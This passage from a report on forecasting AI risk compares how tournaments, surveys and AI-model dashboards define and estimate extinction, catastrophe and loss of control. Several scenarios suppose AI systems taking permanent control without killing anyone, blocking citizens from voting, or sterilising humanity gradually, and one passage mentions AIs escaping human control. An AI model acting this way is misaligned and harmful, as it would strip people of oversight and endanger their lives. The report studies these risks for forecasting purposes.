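FRI came closest to asking about loss of control when it asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. But some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, and FRI conceded that its wording would cover cases where people chose to defer to AI advisers they trusted.

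Greenblatt suggested a test that would be easier to apply, under which AIs are in control if they could easily kill or torture humans should they want to. He added that the question should leave out successors whom people had deliberately chosen and would still be happy with on reflection. FRI called the test a helpful direction for future work.

The harder part is agreeing on what counts as losing control, not judging whether the loss is permanent. FRI's own definition already requires a guess about the distant future, since no judge in 2100 could confirm that a collapse will last a million years. FRI has also managed to define a loss of control on a small scale. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) kept the 5,000-person threshold for its main question but included another about AI taking over administrative power by 2030. That question would resolve as yes if,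 for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A judge could rule on that, but such an event would be local and probably reversible, so it would only be a warning sign of permanent disempowerment.

### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

Other researchers have asked about disempowerment and extinction in a single question. The best-known example is Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

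That median is higher than the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave to extinction by 2100, but the wider wording may not be the reason, because the AI Impacts question had no deadline and its respondents were a much larger and different group. The answers also can't be separated into extinction and disempowerment.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the combined wording. It put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and nearly all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers don't show how much of the risk is disempowerment, because an AI that escapes human control might go on to kill everyone. The answers may also largely reflect what people have already written about AI risk.

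*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. In February 2026, their median estimate for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore give very different answers if they interpreted "disempowerment" differently.

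None of these surveys measured loss of control separately. The MIT study came closer, because its experts rated each risk separately, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes AI systems pursuing unintended goals among its examples. But the experts judged how likely each risk was to have catastrophic results within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives mass deaths and $100 billion in losses as examples of such results, and a quiet takeover might cause neither.

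A question about loss of control would also have to specify how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the consequences could range from no catastrophe to human extinction. It notes that computer viruses have long spread in ways that are almost impossible to reverse without the internet collapsing.

### Four scenarios

The table applies the three sets of definitions to four scenarios, assuming that AI is the cause and that events begin before 2100.

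| Scenario | XPT | 2023 follow-up | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million people die within five years and humanity recovers | Catastrophe | Not existential | Not existential |
| A sudden disaster leaves 10,000 survivors | Catastrophe | Existential only if the collapse lasts a million years | Existential if they have lost the prospect of recovery |
| AIs take permanent control without killing anyone | Neither | Not existential | Existential, unless the AIs' future is itself a good one |
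| Births fall slowly over centuries | Neither | Not existential | Existential if humanity cannot reverse the fall |

Under the XPT's threshold, the disaster would count as extinction only if the number of survivors fell from 10,000 to below 5,000 by the end of 2100. If the survivors died out in 2150, the follow-up's definition would apply, because the population would have been below 1 million since before 2100. If their number instead grew by 1% a year, it would pass 1 million in about 460 years. A dark age of 900,000 years would not meet the million-year rule.

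Ord's definition doesn't require that wait. Ten thousand survivors is near the bottom of the range in which Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not. If those survivors had a 60% chance of dying out, the disaster would count as existential at Greaves's 50% cut-off but not at 90%.

One of the follow-up's sceptics pointed out that an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity would have no reason to hurry and could sterilise people gradually. The XPT's catastrophe question counts deaths, so it would not include the prevented births. Even if births stopped entirely, too many people would still be alive in 2100 to meet either study's definition of extinction or collapse. Under Ord's definition, the catastrophe would happen when humanity lost the ability to reverse the decline, perhaps centuries before the last person died.

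## Weigh the figures against later evidence

Many of the extinction forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) are far below 1%, where people's sense of probability is least reliable. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Morris (2023) says people usually treat a very unlikely event as having zero probability, but overestimate its probability when a researcher asks them to think about it. Morris left open whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2030, 0.0001%, lies between those two numbers.

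### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, and *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes the tournament report's account of the results. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, reductions by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

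titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of unsure people to drift towards whatever number they have just seen or have in mind. "One in" calls up lotteries and lightning. Percentages may anchor people too, because the ones they meet in daily life nearly always lie between 1 and 100. So the second set of answers isn't a corrected version of the first. It is also hard to believe. The average extinction rate in the fossil record, about 1 in 12,000 over the same period, is more than a thousand times higher than 1 in 15 million, even before counting any danger humans have invented.

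The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which one changed the answers. Readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One offered to bet on the examples and suggested a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing examples of common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the percentage group gave lower answers, the examples would be responsible.

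Critics inferred that anchoring might have produced the tournament's own forecasts. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. One critic accepted that but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of nearly a million could still be large. If, for example, superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of a thousand and experts' by ten thousand, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would become 0.00038% and the experts' 3% would become 0.0003%, nearly eliminating the eightfold gap between the groups.

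Participants also had other numbers to anchor on. FRI's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the probability of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a respectable person could give. Anchors like these could have raised some forecasts and kept others from going higher.

The wording of the threshold may have caused a different error. Vasco Grilo, who has analysed the individual forecasts, suggested in a comment on Morris's post that many people who answered the extinction question were imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. Leaving only 5,000 survivors would require a loss of 99.99994%. He proposed asking about several intermediate thresholds and splitting the extinction question into steps, which he expected to produce much lower forecasts.

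A lower estimate would not necessarily be more accurate. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5^6 is about 1.6%). The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. Similarly, an AI able to kill 99% of humanity might be unusually capable of killing the rest.

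### A median hides most of the disagreement

FRI's public data include 163 forecasts from experts and superforecasters of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The nonzero forecasts range from about 1 in 100 billion to about 92%. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of these, the range is still about 1 in a million to 37%.

Seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the probability of extinction caused by AI at exactly zero. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. Taken literally, a zero means that such an extinction is impossible and that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind.

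With forecasts this far apart, the choice of average matters a great deal:

| Average of the non-zero forecasts | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | About 0.4% |
| Median | About 1% |
| Ordinary mean | About 9% |

The two means come from averaging yearly risks and compounding the result over 78 years. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* forecasts, so a single zero would make it zero, and an analyst has to drop the zeros before using it. A median can keep them, because a zero counts as just another low answer.

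The ordinary mean has a good argument behind it. If a reader thinks each of *n* forecasters is equally likely to be the one with the right probability, the rules of probability give

P(extinction) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

But a few high answers can dominate that sum. If five people in a hundred say 40%, they add two percentage points to the mean. Two more points would nearly double the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but would make their 0.38% for extinction about six times as high. So a few careless or eccentric answers can distort a mean forecast of extinction far more than a mean forecast of catastrophe.

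The confidence intervals in the tournament report can give a false impression of agreement. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only twice the lower end. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explained, the interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the group's median. It doesn't show how unsure each forecaster was, or how far the median might be from the truth.

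### Who answered, and how carefully

People who think the experts' figures are too high usually cite the experts' ties to effective altruism. But the 42% figure for meetup attendance covers experts in every field, so we can't infer the share among the AI specialists from it. It also leaves unclear whether attendees began worrying about these risks before or after they went to a meetup. Another reader of the announcement suspected a broader selection effect, in which experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison, since they would be giving up similarly valuable time.

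The superforecasters had biases too. One recalled that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

Some participants also complained about the quality of the answers. One remembered a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live, and others who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Another said that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion. A third participant, however, spent about 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics, so effort clearly varied. These are a few people's memories, and a median can withstand some nonsensical answers, but they are evidence against assuming that everyone in the tournament deliberated steadily for months.

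Reciprocal scores, which measured how well people predicted other participants' answers, are one way to identify the more careful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk from every source. The top-scoring fifth of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

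If predicting people and predicting events are the same skill, the headline figures are too high. But the scores may instead reflect how well participants knew each other's views. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified. A fifth of 30 AI experts is also only six people.

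### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

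Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
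| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they aren't independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The results together support that view more strongly than one result would, but much less strongly than four independent results would.

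On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters, and both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. The experts therefore expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but that faster progress occurred in only one.

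Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and the no-change rule would likewise have always been right about human extinction so far.

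Finally, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so we can't use participants' accuracy about 2024 to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The AI results weaken one argument for a low forecast, that advanced AI was a long way off. They aren't evidence about whether an AI would want to, or could, hunt down the last few thousand people. Agreement on timing alone wouldn't have closed the gap between the two groups' forecasts either. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was still only 1%.

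Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd was more bullish than most in predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

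Yet most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Superforecasters were badly wrong about what AI systems would be able to do, but the jump in ability did not immediately transform the world outside the tests. A forecast of mass death depends on AI's abilities and on their effects in the world, so Todd's review gives both sides of the argument about risk reason for caution.

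### Newer forecasts at the same threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive at its start, a threshold close to the XPT's. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

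The same document introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. It began with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. AIRO counts an event if it kills at least 10% of the global population and AI is the "proximate cause". The launch document gives no five-year limit for the deaths, so a slower disaster might count in AIRO but not in the XPT.

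| AI catastrophe forecasts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts. FRI asked different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2030 figures are almost the same, but the LEAP experts were forecasting a period about half as long, so the yearly risk they forecast was higher.

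The Forecasting Research Institute defined "rapid" progress as AI that by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and "slow" progress as AI that remains a capable assistant. The experts' forecast for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. For readers who think AI is on the rapid path, the relevant figure is 10%, which is close to the 12% from 2022.

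LEAP also asked about a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%. In the XPT, superforecasters were much less worried than experts, but here they were slightly more worried. The XPT's catastrophe threshold is 16 million times higher than 50 deaths, so forecasts like these can't replace forecasts of a catastrophe on that scale, though it may be possible to check them soon.

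The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12.3%, almost exactly the 12% from the XPT's AI experts. Its 19% for a catastrophe from any cause is close to the 20% from experts in all fields. These matches are weaker support than they seem, because AIRO's models search the web and read sources before answering and may be repeating the XPT's figures, which are among the most quoted estimates available. The models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

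FRI trusts the models partly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's own test of forecasting. But superforecasters' short-range accuracy was no guide to who was right on long-range risk, and the same problem applies to a model that matches them at short range. AIRO does improve on the XPT in one respect, since it has a separate question about AI-enabled human disempowerment.

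AIRO runs every week, so its figures need a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, whereas FRI's launch document gave 6%.

### "P(doom)" without a definition

Harford was writing about an argument that began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Millions of people then learned the term "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom.

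Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people misusing AI to systems escaping control. It lists Hubinger's figure beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction and the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to things going "really, really badly". Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute described Amodei's 25% as an estimate of human extinction when it introduced AIRO. The institute had spent months defining the XPT's outcomes, yet it gave his vague phrase the most extreme meaning.

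Harford recalls Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help with extinction forecasts, but the other two steps do. Hubinger's forecast has a clear outcome and a deadline, so it can be compared with LEAP's. Since every extinction is also a catastrophe, Hubinger's forecast implies a probability above 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, over five times the LEAP experts' 2%. Amodei's 25% can't be compared this way, because "really, really badly" could mean extinction or a disaster that killed 1% of humans.
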